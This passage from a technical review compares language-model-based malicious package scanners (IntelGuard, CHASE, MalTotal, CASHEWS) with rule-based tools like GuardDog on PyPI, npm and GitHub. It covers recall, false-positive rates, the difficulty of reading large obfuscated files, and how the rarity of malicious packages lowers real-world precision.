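
### Results on collected packages

The developers of all three systems compared them with GuardDog, a free scanner from Datadog that applies fixed rules. The table shows recall and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless packages that a scanner flags. Most of the false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. PyPI is the main registry for Python packages.

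| System and test set | Recall | False-positive rate | GuardDog: recall | GuardDog: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard, PyPI | 98.5% | 0.5% | 82.2% | 7.6% |
| IntelGuard, npm | 97.7% | 0.2% | 92.4% | 3.6% |
| IntelGuard, obfuscated PyPI | 97.3% | 4.3% | 78.8% | 2.4% |
| CHASE, PyPI | 98.4% | 0.08% | 85.4% | 8.2% |
| MalTotal, Python | 96.9% | 4.3% | 92.9% | 7.5% |
| MalTotal, JavaScript | 88.9% | 3.6% | 84.3% | 15.1% |

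The three systems found more of the malicious packages than GuardDog on every test set, and usually raised fewer false alarms. But the table can't show which of the three is best, because the test sets differ. GuardDog, for example, flagged 4% of the harmless JavaScript packages in one test and 15% in another.

On 4,027 packages, about half of them malicious, IntelGuard's accuracy was 99.0% for PyPI and 98.7% for npm. On a separate set of 2,060 obfuscated PyPI packages, its accuracy was still 96.5%, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.5% to 4.3%. GuardDog raised about half as many false alarms on the obfuscated packages.

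Guo, Song and colleagues attribute much of IntelGuard's success on obfuscated code to the known cases it retrieves. Without such cases, GPT-4o mini missed 85% of the obfuscated malicious packages, and GPT-4o flagged 62% of the harmless ones. But IntelGuard uses a different model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, an earlier system that judges each file without known cases, scored 84% on the same packages when the researchers ran it with GPT-4.1 models, while GPT-4o mini scored 53%. The lack of retrieved cases therefore can't fully explain GPT-4o mini's failure.

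The retrieved cases may matter more on npm, where SocketAI found only 44% of the malicious packages. Guo, Liu and colleagues found a 49-point gap in recall between IntelGuard and SocketAI when both used the same model. The two systems also select code differently, so the retrieved cases may not account for the whole gap.

IntelGuard reached 98.3% accuracy in a test with 959 malicious packages published after January 2025. Its model's training data ended months earlier, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

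Toda and Mori tested CHASE on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages. It ran out of time on 33, including eight malicious ones, but classified all 33 correctly when they tried again. CHASE may do worse on new packages, because the malicious ones in the test were already publicly known. It can search the web and threat databases, so it may have found warnings that didn't exist when those packages first appeared. It also reads only a package's two usual starting files and the files that one of them imports. An earlier study found that about 12% of malicious Python packages act at some point other than installation or import, and their harmful code may be in files that CHASE doesn't read.

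MalTotal found 88% to 90% of the malicious projects in Java, PHP and Go. Two rule-based scanners from Microsoft found at most 64% in any of these languages, and about half or more of their warnings were wrong. The sets were small, with 75 to 143 malicious projects per language.

Rule-based scanning did better in a larger comparison. Guo, Liu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.960 for IntelGuard and 0.933 for GuardDog on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The same person led this study and the development of IntelGuard. The method may favour GuardDog, though, because the experts who checked the malicious packages looked mainly at the places GuardDog and another rule-based scanner had flagged.

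### Code that the model never reads

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is often 200,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. JavaScript files can be longer than that because many developers bundle their own code and its libraries into one file. Obfuscation adds more text, and in one example turned a program of 6 tokens into one of 790. A scanner can split a file that is too long, cut it short or skip it.

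In June 2026, attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, an npm package with over 100,000 weekly downloads. The malicious code was in a 4.5-megabyte file, a size scanners often skip, according to *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026).

CASHEWS prepares such files for a model. It decodes hidden text, and decodes again if the result contains more hidden text. It then separates the bundled modules, removes code that doesn't seem to affect any sensitive operation, and shortens long names and values. If it can't safely tell which code matters, it keeps the original. If the result is still too long, the scanner reads only the three pieces with the highest number of sensitive operations and sources of private data.

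The researchers tested CASHEWS on 512 files of more than 25,000 tokens, 166 of them malicious. They counted a skipped file as harmless, since a registry could not have people read them all. These are the results for a scanner that asks the model for a verdict in a single prompt:

| Model | Files read: original | Files read: with CASHEWS | Malicious files missed: original | Malicious files missed: with CASHEWS |
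|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 100% | 36.7% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.7% | 100% | 34.9% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.7% | 100% | 34.3% | 15.7% |

Coverage rose from 69–86% to at least 98.8% with a scanner that uses several prompts. False-positive rates rose by at most 1.7 percentage points with either scanner.

DeepSeek's verdict on a shorter file changed after CASHEWS decoded it. The model had called the obfuscated version a probable commercial library for Google Ads, but in the decoded version it found a function that sent licence credentials to an unknown address.

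Even when the scanner read something from every large file, the models missed 16% to 21% of the malicious ones. In some large bundles, the harmful piece ranked fourth, so the model never received it. Preparing short files could also make results worse. On the full collection of 4,884 files, most of them short, GPT-5.6 Luna missed 9.5% of the malicious files with the several-prompt scanner and 13.1% after CASHEWS prepared them. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues therefore recommend CASHEWS mainly for large files. They are affiliated with Socket, which sells package scanning. They did not compare CASHEWS with a rule-based scanner.

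Long code seems to be harder to judge even when it fits in the context window. In a pilot study for MalTotal, DeepSeek V3 missed 16% of the malicious JavaScript projects that it could read whole, but only 2% when people had extracted the relevant code. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-14B caught 92% of malicious packages with less than 5 kilobytes of code and 58% of larger ones. The paper attributes the drop to the context window, but 5 kilobytes is only about a thousand tokens, so many of the larger packages should have fit. OSSGadget, one of Microsoft's rule-based scanners, had recall only five percentage points lower on the larger packages, though about half of its warnings were wrong.

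Removing too much code also makes detection worse. MalTotal's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.86 when the model received only the lines directly involved in a sensitive operation instead of the whole functions containing them.

### One malicious package in a thousand

As with security flaws, a scanner's precision depends on how common malicious packages are. Nobody knows their true share, and *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023) notes that studies have assumed 10% or 1%. Data from a live registry suggest a lower share. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues ran a detector that doesn't use a language model on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. It found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day, or about one in 1,000 of those scanned, and may have missed others.

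Suppose a scanner has 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, close to IntelGuard's results on PyPI. If 100 of 100,000 packages are malicious, it flags 99 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 99 of about 599 warnings are right, or one in six. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a share b of malicious packages,

- precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

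The same scanner would have these levels of precision:

| Share of packages that are malicious | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in IntelGuard's PyPI test | 99.5% |
| 17%, as in CHASE's test | 97.5% |
| 1% | 66.7% |
| 0.1% | 16.5% |

A test set with many malicious samples makes a scanner's warnings look far more trustworthy than they would be in a registry, where malicious packages are rarer. F1 is inflated too because it includes precision. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the share of malicious samples, but they may still change if the registry's packages differ in kind from the test samples.

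When malicious packages are rare, a small difference in the false-positive rate can greatly change the share of flagged packages that are malicious. In IntelGuard's PyPI test, the most accurate version of MalGuard, a detector trained on features of the code, missed 104 of 1,000 malicious packages, while IntelGuard missed 15. But MalGuard raised only one false alarm, compared with IntelGuard's five. At those rates, if one package in 1,000 were malicious, 47% of the packages MalGuard flagged would be malicious, compared with 16% for IntelGuard. A registry with few reviewers might therefore prefer MalGuard despite its lower accuracy.

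False-alarm rates this small are hard to measure. CHASE's 0.08% comes from two false alarms among 2,475 harmless packages. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%, so CHASE's precision in a registry could be anywhere from 25% to 90%.

PyPI receives about 2,500 packages a day, based on Montaruli and colleagues' data. The scanner in the example would flag two or three malicious ones and about 12 harmless ones. If each check took 10 minutes, as at Tencent, reviewing them would take about two and a half hours. A small team could do that, but reviewers who repeatedly see false warnings may start to dismiss real ones. PyPI ended an earlier scanning trial after two years because it produced too many false positives.

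Companies that check only the packages they use can accept a higher false-positive rate. Montaruli and colleagues set their detector to a false-positive rate of 10% for a company with 1,596 packages, and it raised only 1.24 false alarms a day.

Running a low-compute filter first also helps. Nextron's rules pass about 4% of new files and packages to a language model. Suppose the rules kept 95% of the malicious ones, and one in 1,000 was malicious to begin with. About 2.3% of what reaches the model would be malicious, and the example scanner's precision would rise from 16.5% to about 82%. This estimate is optimistic because the remaining harmless packages are those that look suspicious, so the model would probably flag more than 0.5% of them.

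### Finds in live collections

Guo, Song and colleagues ran IntelGuard on PyPI from July to October 2025 and found 54 malicious packages that they describe as previously unreported. PyPI's administrators confirmed 24. The other 30 had disappeared from the registry before the researchers submitted them, and a public database lists them as malicious. This shows that IntelGuard can find malicious packages outside a test set, but the researchers don't report how many false alarms it raised. Toda and Mori haven't yet tested CHASE on a live registry.

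Zhao and colleagues give a fuller account of MalTotal's warnings. They scanned about 120,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, choosing ones whose popularity looked artificial. MalTotal flagged 1,553, and security researchers reviewed them all:

| Result of the review | Projects |
|---|---|
| Malicious and previously unknown | 564 |
| False alarm | 502 |
| Described by its author as being for security testing, research or malware collection | 487 |

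MalTotal's precision on the GitHub projects was 36% if only the 564 count as correct, and 68% if the self-described research projects count too. On the collected Python and JavaScript packages, it had been 93% to 96%. Precision was lower on GitHub because so few of the projects there were malicious. MalTotal flagged a smaller share of the harmless projects on GitHub, less than 1% compared with about 4% in the collected sets. The review doesn't show how many malicious projects MalTotal missed, because nobody checked the projects it hadn't flagged.

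Most of the false alarms were legitimate tools that behave like malware, such as programs for controlling a computer remotely. The 487 research projects were harder to classify, because their code may do exactly what malware does. The reviewers excluded them based on the authors' project descriptions, but an attacker could write the same thing.
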